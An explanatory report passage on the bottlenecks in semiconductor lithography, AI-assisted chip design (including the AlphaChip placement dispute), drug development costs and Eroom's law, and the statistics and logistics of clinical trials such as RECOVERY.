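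A free-electron laser would produce EUV light without tin, which can damage the mirrors. An accelerator sends electrons at nearly the speed of light between rows of magnets with alternating poles, which make the electrons wiggle and give off light. Designers can choose the light's wavelength by changing the electrons' energy or the magnets. One accelerator could supply several lithography machines, although a breakdown would stop all of them. Researchers had proposed free-electron lasers for EUV lithography by 2015, including a compact design. Commercial EUV machines still used tin plasma when they entered volume production in 2019, and synchrotrons remained research tools.

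Chipmakers could also change the optics or the wavelength again. ASML is working on "hyper-NA" machines with an even wider aperture, which could cost $1 billion each, LaPedus reports. An industry group called Blue-X is studying 3.1 nm light, which would print features of about 3 nm with an aperture of 0.33 and a k1 of 0.32. Today's mirrors reflect only a narrow band around 13.5 nm, so developers would need new mirrors as well as a new light source.

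## Can AI shorten chip design and lithography?

To bring out a new generation of chips, engineers develop the manufacturing process, design chips for it, make the masks, send trial wafers through the fab and raise the yield (the share of chips that work). Some of these stages overlap, because customers start designing chips before the process is ready. AI can easily speed up computation but has much less effect on the time a wafer spends in the fab.

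| Stage | What takes the time | Computation or waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Process research | Trying new materials and steps on wafers, with some simulation | Mostly waiting for wafers |
| Chip design | Writing, checking and laying out the circuits | Mostly computation and engineers' work |
| Mask making | Calculating the patterns, then writing and inspecting the masks | Computation, then machine time |
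| Wafer trials | Sending wafers through every step | Almost all waiting |
| Raising yield | Finding defects, changing the process, running more wafers | Mostly waiting, with some data analysis |

TSMC allows five to seven years for a whole node, including the time to build capacity. Designing a chip typically takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Sequoia has invested in a company that hopes to speed up chip design, so it has a reason to stress how slow the process is.

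### How long a wafer takes

An average fab needs 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. At that rate, a leading chip with roughly 100 layers would take 100 to 150 days. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days for a 2 nm wafer, which falls within that range.

Robert Leachman, who studies chip factories at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that chips had become more complex faster than the tools used to make them had become more productive.

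Much of the wait is not physically necessary. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, promises to finish 2 nm wafers in 50 days by processing them one at a time instead of in batches, and to finish urgent orders in 15 days. If it manages 15 days, at least 105 of the usual 120 days must come from queues, batches and other aspects of how fabs operate. Wafers queue because fabs keep their expensive machines busy. An urgent order can jump the queue, but a fab can't treat every order as urgent. Rapidus has not started mass production, so it has yet to show that it can meet these targets at scale.

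Better scheduling could shorten the queues. TSMC now uses graphics processors (GPUs) to plan wafers' routes through its fabs. NVIDIA (2026), which makes the GPUs, reports "notable improvements" in productivity but gives no figure.

### Correcting the mask in advance

Chip features are so small compared with the wavelength of the light that an exact copy of the circuit on the mask would print badly. Light spreads as it leaves the mask, so corners become round, lines come out too short and neighbouring shapes blur together. Vivek Singh of NVIDIA told Data Center Dynamics that even a $300 million "camera" doesn't have the resolution chipmakers need (*TSMC and Synopsys use Nvidia cuLitho in chip production*).

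Chipmakers therefore distort the mask so that the print comes out right. This is computational lithography, and it is one of the ways they have lowered k1, the process factor in the formula for the smallest printable feature. The usual method works by trial and error on a computer:

1. Software simulates how light passes through the mask and how the resist reacts.
2. It compares the simulated print with the intended circuit.
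3. It moves the edges of the mask shapes to reduce the errors, and may add bars too thin to print that improve the shapes next to them.
4. It repeats the simulation until the errors are small enough.

Inverse lithography starts from the intended print and looks for the mask that would produce it. In simplified form, the software chooses the mask that minimises:

error = sum over all points of (simulated print − intended print)²

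The software can change any part of the mask, so it often produces curved shapes that no engineer would have drawn. These take more computing but can print more accurately than "Manhattan" shapes, which have only horizontal and vertical edges.

Computing a full set of masks can take 30 million or more hours of processor time, according to eeNews Europe's *TSMC, Synopsys using Nvidia's AI-capable cuLitho for production*. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA cuLitho Computational Lithography Platform is Moving to Production at TSMC* calls this step a traditional bottleneck for new nodes.

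### What cuLitho saves

NVIDIA's cuLitho software moves these calculations from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs. TSMC started moving it into production in 2024. The companies have published several measures of the improvement, which differ greatly.

| Reported improvement | What the companies compared |
|---|---|
| 350 systems replace 40,000 | Systems with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs against CPU systems |
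| 45 times faster | Curved masks, in tests on TSMC and NVIDIA's shared workflows |
| Nearly 60 times faster | Manhattan masks, in the same tests |
| A further 2 times faster | cuLitho with generative AI against cuLitho alone |
| 20–50% better | Cost-effectiveness or turnaround at TSMC against CPUs, for the same cost of ownership |

NVIDIA reported the first figure and the generative AI result. The second and third figures appear in Design & Reuse's *TSMC and Synopsys Bring Breakthrough NVIDIA Computational Lithography Platform to Production*. In the generative AI method, AI drafts a nearly correct mask and conventional physics software finishes it, so the AI's mistakes shouldn't reach the wafer.

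The 20–50% figure NVIDIA published in June 2026 is the best guide to what a chipmaker gains. A GPU system costs many times as much as a CPU system, so a large speed-up per system can mean only a modest speed-up per dollar.

Thirty million hours of calculation would take about a month on 40,000 CPUs. Cutting that by 20–50% would save one to two weeks, and a 45-fold speed-up would save nearly the whole month. Either saving would help, especially if engineers revise the masks several times, but the wafers would still need about four months in the fab. Cheap computing may matter more if it makes curved masks affordable, which could improve the print itself.

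### The AlphaChip dispute

Chip designers also have to decide where to put the circuits. A chip has dozens of blocks, each with a great many tiny logic gates and some large components called macros, such as memory. Bad placement lengthens the wires, which slows signals and wastes power.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described an AI system that places macros. They reported that it could produce layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in under six hours, instead of months. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

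AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. It places macros one at a time on a grid, and a simpler method then arranges clusters of logic gates around them. Only then does the program get its score:

score = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

All three quantities are quick estimates, because fully wiring and testing each layout would take too long. AlphaChip first trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours, a stage called pre-training, and then took up to six hours on each new block.

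The article compared AlphaChip's layouts with those of human designers on five blocks of Google's AI chips, the TPUs. On all five, the latest signal in AlphaChip's layout missed its deadline by less than the latest signal in the human one. AlphaChip's layouts also had shorter wires on three blocks and used less power on three, but the total lateness of all signals was lower on only two. "Superior or comparable" is a fair description of these results, but five blocks are a small sample.

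Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argued that AlphaChip was worse than human designers, commercial software and a much older method called simulated annealing. Annealing starts with a complete layout and tries many random moves and swaps. It keeps every change that helps and sometimes accepts one that makes the layout worse, so it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre result. AlphaChip can't move a macro it has already placed, which Markov considered a handicap. He also objected that the six-hour figure left out pre-training, that the score ignored timing, and that Google had not released the blocks other researchers would need to check the results.

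Markov relied heavily on tests from the University of California, San Diego. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues published these tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and revised them in 2025. Kahng had written the commentary that Nature ran alongside Google's article, and he later retracted that commentary.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego group had not tested the method Google described. They said the group had skipped pre-training, used 26 programs to gather experience instead of 512, stopped training too early and chosen chips made with old 45 nm and 12 nm technology. They also said that on one processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it achieved in six hours with it.

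They also pointed to AlphaChip's use in real products. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the third. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. In a blind test at Google in 2020 on 20 blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 and lost on four, and beat another on 15 and lost on one. Google says the tools' licences prevent it from publishing the full comparison.

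A Google employee also alleged fraud in the research, and sued the company after it fired him. Goldie and her colleagues deny misconduct and say he told a Google investigator that he had no evidence of fraud. Nature investigated the paper's claims and let it stand, with an addendum, in September 2024. Goldie and her co-authors also complained that Markov had not disclosed his job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, or that he had co-written one of the studies he reviewed. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published Markov's article, has since added an expression of concern about the article's disclosures and is investigating.

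The San Diego group's revised tests, which have passed peer review, answer most of Google's technical objections. Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, doubled the recommended training and added designs in 7 nm technology. They ran 256 experience-gathering programs, fewer than Google's 512, but cited Google researchers as saying that running more would only save time. The table gives the total wire length, in metres, for their three 7 nm designs.

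| Design | AlphaChip | Annealing | Commercial tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot | 8.9 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| MemPool Group | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

Cadence's commercial tool was best on all three. On a 45 nm version of BlackParrot, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing and 8,000 times as much as Cadence's tool. Google had objected to comparisons with software newer than its own, but the 2019 and 2020 versions of Cadence's tool also beat AlphaChip on Ariane.

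AlphaChip's score may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that across 30 layouts, better scores correlated only moderately with shorter wires (a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation with timing was below 0.1.

Some of the results favour Google. Pre-training let AlphaChip handle a design with 532 macros on which training from scratch had failed, and its layouts had less total signal lateness than those made by annealing in six of nine cases. But pre-training saved little time on the smaller Ariane designs.

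According to Cheng and colleagues, no outside group had published a successful reproduction of Google's results by November 2025. One critic told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the dispute by running the public tests itself. AlphaChip may still work better on TPU blocks than on the public designs, but Google's use of it doesn't show that a commercial tool would have done worse. Mirhoseini and Goldie have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million to automate chip design.

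The outcome of this argument matters less for the speed of chip development than it might seem. Cadence's tool placed the 7 nm BlackParrot in 39 minutes, and the human experts in the San Diego tests took less than 12 hours per design. Google's comparison gives months for human designers because they repeat the process. Mirhoseini and colleagues explain that designers may wait up to 72 hours for software to evaluate a layout, then change it and wait again. Twenty 72-hour rounds would take two months, so a placement tool saves a lot of time only if it reduces the number of rounds.

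### Agents that write and check designs

Newer AI systems work on earlier stages of design. Engineers usually describe a chip in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves through the circuits on each clock cycle. Language models can write this code, run design software on it and correct their mistakes.

AI assistants have made simple chip design much easier. *From RTL to Prompt Coding*, a 2026 paper on teaching beginners, describes 18 high-school students who worked in eight groups with an AI assistant. In 90 minutes, every group designed a working circuit that could send images to a screen. The designs were for 130 nm technology, which is more than twenty years old, and anyone who wanted the finished chip would still have to wait for a fab to make it.

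In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of circuits that AI agents designed in two ways. Some agents wrote RTL directly. Others wrote a more general program, used a compiler to turn it into RTL and then improved the result. Across 11 tasks, the second approach produced circuits that ran 2.6 times as fast on average. The team didn't need a fab because it tested the circuits on FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture.

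According to *NL2GDS* (2026), earlier language-model systems stopped before physical layout. NL2GDS uses open-source tools to turn a plain-language description into a layout file that a fab can use. *Beacon* (2026), which describes a system that uses several agents to choose the main features of AI chips, notes that existing design agents learn mainly from compilers, simulations, rule checks and people. This feedback arrives quickly, but its accuracy is limited by the models behind it.

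AI's effect on verification, or checking that a design does what its engineers intended, is harder to judge. Cadence and Siemens both launched AI agents for verification in 2026, and researchers have built tests such as HWE-Bench, in which agents repair real hardware bugs. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists all three. Repair tests use known bugs, but a chip company also needs to know how many undiscovered bugs an agent would catch before manufacturing starts.

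### What instant design would save

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to develop, with six months for design, including the masks, and then three wafer trials of four months each. Suppose also that each stage starts only after the previous one ends. These are round numbers for illustration.

| Change | Design (months) | Wafer trials (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 18 |
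| Instant design | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| One trial fewer | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Instant design and one trial fewer | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Instant design and 50-day trials | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Design takes six months, a third of the cycle, so making it instant would shorten the cycle by a third. Shortening it further would require fewer or faster trials. Avoiding one trial would save four months.

### Can AI reduce the number of trials?

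Better verification is one way to avoid a trial. If a bug is found only in the finished chip, the company may have to make new masks and wait another four months. An AI agent that found the bug before the first masks were made would save far more time than one that only wrote the code faster.

Simulation is the main hope for shortening process research. NVIDIA reports that its software makes TSMC's chemistry simulations 50 times faster on average, so engineers can reject more materials before they try any on a wafer. TSMC is also exploring a virtual fab in which it could test equipment layouts before buying anything. NVIDIA doesn't say how many wafer trials either tool has saved.

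AI can also make each trial more informative. TSMC uses machine learning to find patterns in hundreds of thousands of process measurements and reduce the variation between wafers. If the standard deviation between wafers falls by half, engineers need only a quarter as many wafers to detect an improvement of a given size. The wafers in a batch go through the fab together, so using fewer of them saves money but hardly any time.

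Another approach is Bayesian optimisation, the method the HALHF team used to design its plasma collider. *A hierarchical expected improvement method for Bayesian optimization* (2019) applied a version of it to a laser that heats a wafer for 60 seconds. This version found better settings than two earlier methods, but only in a simulation. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues applied Bayesian optimisation to cutting wafers into separate chips in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025). Several of them work for the equipment maker ASM Pacific Technology.

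Heating and cutting suit this method because engineers can test each step by itself. The optimiser normally needs the result of one round before it chooses the next. HALHF's optimiser took 80 rounds, which would take 26 years if each round required a 120-day pass through a fab. Engineers can try many settings in each batch, but they still have to wait for its results before they can use them.

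## Why does each new drug cost more to develop than the last?

A drug takes nearly ten years on average from the start of laboratory and animal testing to approval, and only about one candidate in twelve is approved, according to Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*. The cost of each new drug therefore includes the cost of about eleven failures. Drug developers also wait much longer for results than chipmakers, who find out in about four months whether a new process works on a wafer.

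### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, worked with Blanckley, Boldon and Warrington to calculate how many new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars the drug industry spent on research and development, adjusted for inflation. They found that this number halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. They called the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

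The number of new drugs per billion dollars halved between six and seven times in sixty years, so a billion dollars bought roughly a hundredth as many in 2010 as in 1950. Scannell gives the same figure in a later essay for the OECD. The measure is crude because it counts a cure and a slightly more convenient pill equally. But the average new drug would have to be vastly better than in 1950 to make up for a hundredfold fall.

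Laboratory tools improved greatly over the same decades. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and that DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

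The number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that it has since "bumped around flat". *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a study that Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) discuss in *Journal Club*, also puts the turning point around 2010. Across the industry, a new drug therefore costs about as much after inflation as it did in 2010, and about a hundred times as much as in 1950.

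Costs at the largest companies have kept rising. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that their average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025 (*Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*). General inflation would have raised the 2010 figure to about $1.76 billion, so the real increase was about 50%. Real costs would have more than tripled if they had continued to double every nine years.

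Both trends can be true because Deloitte follows only 20 companies, up from 12 when it started. Small and medium-sized companies accounted for 64% of the new drugs approved in 2018, according to a report that Sertkaya and colleagues cite.

### Why the cost estimates differ

Drug companies rarely disclose what they spent on each drug, so researchers have to estimate it. Sertkaya and colleagues, who worked for the US Department of Health and Human Services or one of its contractors, started with the cost per trial patient. They took these costs from databases of contracts that drug companies had negotiated. Phase 3 trials, the large trials that test whether a drug works well enough for approval, cost about $53,000 per patient. With 630 patients per trial and nearly three trials per drug, that comes to $89 million per drug.

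They then divided the cost of each stage by the chance that a candidate entering it would reach the market.

| Stage | Cost per candidate | Candidates per approved drug | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | $11.8 million | 11.8 | $139 million |
| Phase 1 (safety, in a small group) | $7.1 million | 8.0 | $57 million |
| Phase 2 (early evidence of benefit) | $21.0 million | 4.8 | $101 million |
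| Phase 3 | $89.3 million | 1.7 | $154 million |

FDA review and studies after approval bring the total to $516 million. Without the spending on failed drugs, it would be $173 million. Sertkaya and colleagues also added a cost of capital of 11% a year, which counts a dollar spent ten years before approval as about three dollars and raises the total to $879 million.

Failures matter even more for cancer drugs. Developing a successful one costs $85 million, about half the average for all drugs. But only 4.1% of candidates succeed, so the full cost is $1.2 billion, well above average.

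The best-known estimate, from DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts, is $2,558 million, or about $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars, a little over three times the government figure. Nearly all of the gap comes from the cost of running trials, which the Tufts group put at $339 million per drug and Sertkaya and colleagues at $117 million. There were no good data on laboratory costs, so Sertkaya and colleagues assumed the same ratio of laboratory to trial costs as Tufts. Their lower estimate for trials therefore lowered their estimate for laboratory work too.

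Both groups have reasons to favour their own estimates. The health department pays for many Americans' medicines, and Sertkaya and colleagues conclude that there may be room to lower prices without harming innovation. Drug companies use high development costs to defend high prices. According to the software company IntuitionLabs, the campaign group Public Citizen claimed in 2001 that the industry provided 65% of the Tufts centre's funding. The government estimate may be too low, because its data left out some early trials and trials outside the United States.

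Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues work at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025), they compared the research spending that over 260 listed companies reported to regulators with the number of patient-months in those companies' trials, rather than use contract prices or confidential surveys. A patient-month is one patient in a trial for one month. Each extra patient-month went with about $6,500 of extra spending, including a share of laboratory research and overheads. They then applied this rate to the trials of 38 drugs approved in 2019.

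The median cost was $708 million and the mean was $1.31 billion. Two unusually expensive drugs account for much of the difference. Leaving them out reduces the mean to $950 million. One was a cancer drug that its developer tested for many uses at once, and the other was an osteoporosis drug with very large trials.

Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* reports that the average cost of developing a drug rose by 20% between 2024 and 2025. Deloitte calculates this average by dividing drug companies' total research spending by the number of drugs in late-stage development, so part of the increase came from a 4.6% fall in the number of late-stage drugs. Deloitte also sells advice to drug companies, so it benefits if they worry about their productivity.

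| Estimate | Prices | One successful drug | With failures | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues | 2018 | $173 million | $516 million | $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, median | 2019 | $150 million | – | $708 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues, mean | 2019 | $369 million | – | $1,310 million |
| DiMasi and colleagues | 2013 | – | $1,395 million | $2,558 million |
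| Deloitte, large companies | 2025 | – | $2,671 million | Not added |

Deloitte's figure is close to the Tufts one even though it doesn't include a cost of capital. Without that cost, the Tufts figure would be about $1.9 billion in 2025 dollars, which makes Deloitte's about 40% higher. Acquisitions may explain some of the difference. Large companies now get 61% of their late-stage drugs from outside, and Deloitte's figures reflect what they pay for them. Mulcahy and colleagues point out that the price of a drug bought halfway through development covers the seller's expected profits as well as the research.

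*R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) found published estimates ranging from $944 million to $2,826 million in 2019 prices, and concluded that costs had increased over time. The previous Tufts estimate, in *The price of innovation* (2003), was $802 million in 2000 dollars. The later Tufts estimate is 145% higher after adjusting for inflation.

### Scannell's four causes

In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues gave four explanations for Eroom's law, the first of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new pop song would struggle to sell if it had to be better than the Beatles and everybody could get the Beatles' records almost for free. Drug companies face a similar problem because good drugs become cheap after their patents expire. A company with a new blood pressure pill has to persuade doctors and insurers to pay more for it than for pills that already work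 well.

This pushes companies towards diseases with no good treatment, where biology is often the obstacle. For example, Roche tested gantenerumab against Alzheimer's disease in a Phase 3 trial that failed in 2014, according to Swissinfo's *Why drugs are becoming more expensive to develop*. Roche then tried higher doses in two more trials, with nearly 2,000 patients in 30 countries. Both failed in 2022, and running them more efficiently would not have made the drug work.

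The second cause, the "cautious regulator", is organisational. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress tightened the rules for approving drugs. Regulators have since added requirements after each new scandal and rarely removed them. Scannell now thinks the name is unfair, because regulators reflect what society expects, and few people would want researchers to treat patients as they did in 1950.

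Some of this cost looks avoidable without lowering standards. Sertkaya and Berger (2024) estimated in *Drug Development* that the FDA could reduce development costs by 27% if it reviewed drugs more efficiently, resolved problems with companies earlier and made its requirements clearer. The saving is uncertain because they relied partly on a panel of experts and left out what the changes would cost the FDA.

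Scannell's third cause is companies' habit of adding staff and projects without asking whether they would lead to more drugs. Companies could do this because drug research was so profitable for decades. Scannell thinks this has changed somewhat since returns began to fall around 2000. Deloitte's estimate of the annual return on late-stage drugs fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022. It recovered to 7.0% in 2025, or 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes. Even so, 17 of the 20 companies Deloitte covered increased their research spending in 2025.

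Competition can also waste money. High American prices for cancer drugs have drawn many companies to the same few biological targets, which Scannell compares to a gold rush. Most of these companies are likely to lose money, even if each had good reasons to join.

The fourth cause is what Scannell and his colleagues called the "basic research–brute force" bias. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the rapid testing of huge numbers of compounds would improve a drug's chances of succeeding in human trials. Experts disagree about whether those chances have got worse or just failed to improve. Lubroth, summarizing the argument, says success rates have been flat for fifty years, whereas Scannell and Bosley say that drugs fail more often than in the 1970s. Swissinfo reports that the chance of a Phase 1 drug reaching the market fell from 10.4% in a 2014 estimate to 6.7% in data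 for 2014–2023. At the lower rate, a company needs about 15 Phase 1 drugs for each success instead of about ten.

### Better tests or more compounds?

Scannell and Bosley later explained why brute force had helped so little. A company can't test thousands of compounds in people, so it first tests them on models such as isolated proteins, cells in a dish or mice. Scannell and Bosley measured a model's predictive validity as the correlation between its ranking of compounds and their ranking in people. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means the model is useless.

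They treated each compound as having two scores, one in the model and one in people, with both following a bell curve. The company takes forward only compounds that score above some threshold in the model. The share of these that turn out to work is:

share that work = chance of a high score in the model and success in people ÷ chance of a high score in the model

Suppose one compound in 100 would work in people. The formula then gives these results:

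| Correlation between model and people | Compounds tested for each one taken forward | Chance that the chosen compound works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 100,000 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 1,000,000 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 35% |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 helps as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds, yet most scientists would struggle to notice such a small improvement in a model. With a very poor model, testing more compounds barely helps. At a correlation of 0.1, testing a million compounds instead of 10,000 raises the chance of success from 2.6% to 3.3%. Many compounds get top scores in a poor model because of a quirk of the model, and a larger search finds more of these compounds.

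Test quality matters even more when companies put compounds through several tests in a row, as they usually do. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, one candidate in ten would succeed in people, and each test on its own would pass one in ten. If all the correlations are 0.9, a company using four tests needs 22 candidates for each success, and 91% of the candidates that pass are good. If the correlations are 0.3, it needs about 739 candidates per success, and only 48% of those that pass are good. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, the company needs 14 candidates per success, compared with 70 for three tests with correlations of 0.6.

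Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry has used up its best disease models. A good model leads to good drugs, and once a disease has good drugs, companies stop working on it. They move on to diseases whose models are poor, and keep using those models because they have nothing better.

Drugs for excess stomach acid illustrate what a good model can do. Warrington, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, worked on them in the early 1970s with the pharmacologist James Black. As Scannell recalls, the team tested compounds in live animals, where they could measure stomach acid, side effects and how the body handled the drug all at once. The rounds were slow and covered few compounds, but the team learned a lot from each one. Later companies often began by looking for the compound that bound most tightly to a single protein, and found out only afterwards that it had other serious faults.

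The calculations show that a small fall in predictive validity could have cancelled out huge improvements in laboratory tools, but they don't show that it did. To measure validity directly, researchers would have to give large numbers of compounds to people, including many that looked useless or harmful in the laboratory. Scannell also had a commercial interest in the idea, because he used to run a consultancy that assessed models.

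Some indirect evidence supports this. In the government data, drugs against infections succeed nearly four times as often as cancer drugs, and tests on bacteria in a dish probably predict how a drug will work in patients better than tests on tumours in mice do. Scannell and Bosley also attribute the rise in approvals since about 2012 to better models of rare diseases and some types of cancer with simple genetic causes.

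Deloitte puts more emphasis on complicated trials, patients who are hard to recruit and competition between companies. These explanations are partly compatible with Scannell's, but they give priority to simpler trials, which would make each failure cheaper, whereas his gives priority to better models, which would prevent some of the failures.

AI could reduce either problem, but Deloitte says it has not yet saved much time or money. Scannell warns that feeding AI data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start with human data or realistic biology and use AI to learn more from them.

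### Why companies don't build better models

Better models would be valuable to the whole industry, but the company that pays for one may not get the benefit. Cancer researchers told Scannell that they knew their models were poor. If they built a better one and used it to find a promising target, competitors would learn the target from the first published results in patients and could develop their own drugs against it. Academic scientists have little reason to do the work either, because few journal editors are excited by a careful study of whether a mouse responds to old drugs the same way a patient does.

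Companies also have trouble putting a price on a better model. Their financial forecasts usually give each stage of development a fixed chance of success, as if the result of one stage had nothing to do with the next. In 2025 Scannell and John Mellnik proposed splitting that chance in two:

chance of passing a stage = (chance the drug is good × chance that a good drug passes) + (chance the drug is bad × chance that a bad drug passes)

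For example, suppose 20% of the drugs entering Phase 2 are good, and the trial passes 80% of the good drugs and 30% of the bad ones. The company then puts an average of 2.5 drugs through Phase 3 for each good one. If a better measure of the disease reduced the share of bad drugs that pass to 10%, that number would fall to 1.5. Phase 3 costs $89 million per drug, so the company would save about $89 million per good drug, even though the overall Phase 2 pass rate would fall from 40% to 24%.

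## Which parts of a clinical trial can be made faster or cheaper?

A Phase 3 trial is expensive mainly because it needs hundreds or thousands of patients. A company can't just enrol fewer to save money, because a small trial often can't show whether a drug is useful.

### Why trials need so many patients

Patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the drug. Researchers therefore assign them at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and see whether the groups' average results differ. In a small trial, luck alone can produce a large difference. For two equal groups, the number of patients needed is:

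patients per group = 21 ÷ d²

Here d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary from patient to patient. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points and the standard deviation is 15 points, d is 0.2 and each group needs 525 patients. If the drug is half as effective, d is 0.1 and each group needs 2,100.

The 21 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when the drug does nothing, and here they also accept a 10% chance of missing a real effect, which statisticians call 90% power. On a bell curve, these correspond to 1.96 and 1.28 standard deviations. Adding the two numbers, squaring the sum and doubling the result gives 21.

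Trials that count deaths or heart attacks need a different formula, because the number of events matters more than the number of patients:

events in both groups = 42 ÷ (natural logarithm of the risk ratio)²

To detect a 20% cut in risk, researchers have to wait for about 840 events, such as heart attacks. If 4% of patients have a heart attack each year, that takes 21,000 patient-years. The company could follow 7,000 patients for three years or 21,000 for one year, but the larger trial would take longer to enroll, and its shorter follow-up could miss benefits or harms that appear later.

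A more effective drug needs a much smaller trial. If it halved the risk, about 90 events would be enough. However, regulators also want to know about rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, however well the drug works.

### Where the time and money go

Sertkaya and Berger estimate how long a drug typically spends at each stage before the next one begins. The cost shares below come from the government estimate of $516 million per approved drug.

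| Stage | Time until next stage | Share of cost | Main source of serial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 months | 27% | Long animal safety studies |
| Phase 1 | 17 months | 11% | Raising the dose step by step |
| Phase 2 | 27 months | 20% | Waiting to see how patients respond |
| Phase 3 | 26 months | 30% | Waiting for patients' outcomes |
| FDA review | 16 months | 13%, with studies after approval | Little; mostly reading and answering questions |

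Even if the laboratory and animal work took no time, the other stages would still take more than seven years. Companies already save time by starting one stage before they have finished the previous one. For example, Phase 3 trials last 38 months on average, but the FDA's review begins about 26 months after Phase 3 starts.

The length of a trial depends heavily on the disease. Phase 3 cancer trials enrol only 293 patients on average but last 58 months, while trials of drugs against infections enrol 575 and last 33 months. An infection often clears up within weeks, but cancer researchers may have to wait years to see whether patients live longer. Cancer trials also cost about $93,000 per patient, three times as much as trials for infections.

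The delays in setting up a single trial are mostly organisational. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that ethics approval, contracts and data-sharing agreements can each take many months. None of these is a physical constraint, and AI could draft much of the paperwork, but committees and lawyers would still have to agree to it.

Recruitment is also partly an organisational problem, though some diseases have few patients. Swissinfo reports that 81% of people put forward for rare-disease trials turn out to be ineligible. Follow-up, the wait to see what happens to patients, is the clearest example of serial time.

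AI could most easily speed up the analysis stage, which has grown as trials collect more data. The average Phase 3 trial collected about 929,000 datapoints in 2012 and nearly six million in 2025. But much of the expense comes from collecting and checking the data, so a company might save more by collecting less than by speeding up the analysis. The Tufts centre estimates the direct cost of running a Phase 3 trial at $55,700 a day, or about $1.7 million for each month of delay.

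### RECOVERY and other simpler trials

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with Covid-19, is the best evidence that trials can be much faster. Its Oxford-led team finished a draft protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. By 8 June the trial had 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths within 28 days by about a third among patients on ventilators.

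The team made the trial easy for busy hospitals to run. The first protocol was only 22 pages long, BioPharma Dive reports, and on some days hospitals enrolled as many as 500 patients. Staff asked a few questions when a patient joined and usually collected data only once more. The researchers got the rest from National Health Service records, according to their university's submission to REF, the British government's assessment of university research.

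The disease's high death rate also made the trial faster. About a quarter of the patients receiving usual care died within 28 days, so the dexamethasone comparison included over 1,500 deaths after three months. A heart drug trial with the same number of patients and an event rate of 4% a year would have taken more than three years to reach 840 events.

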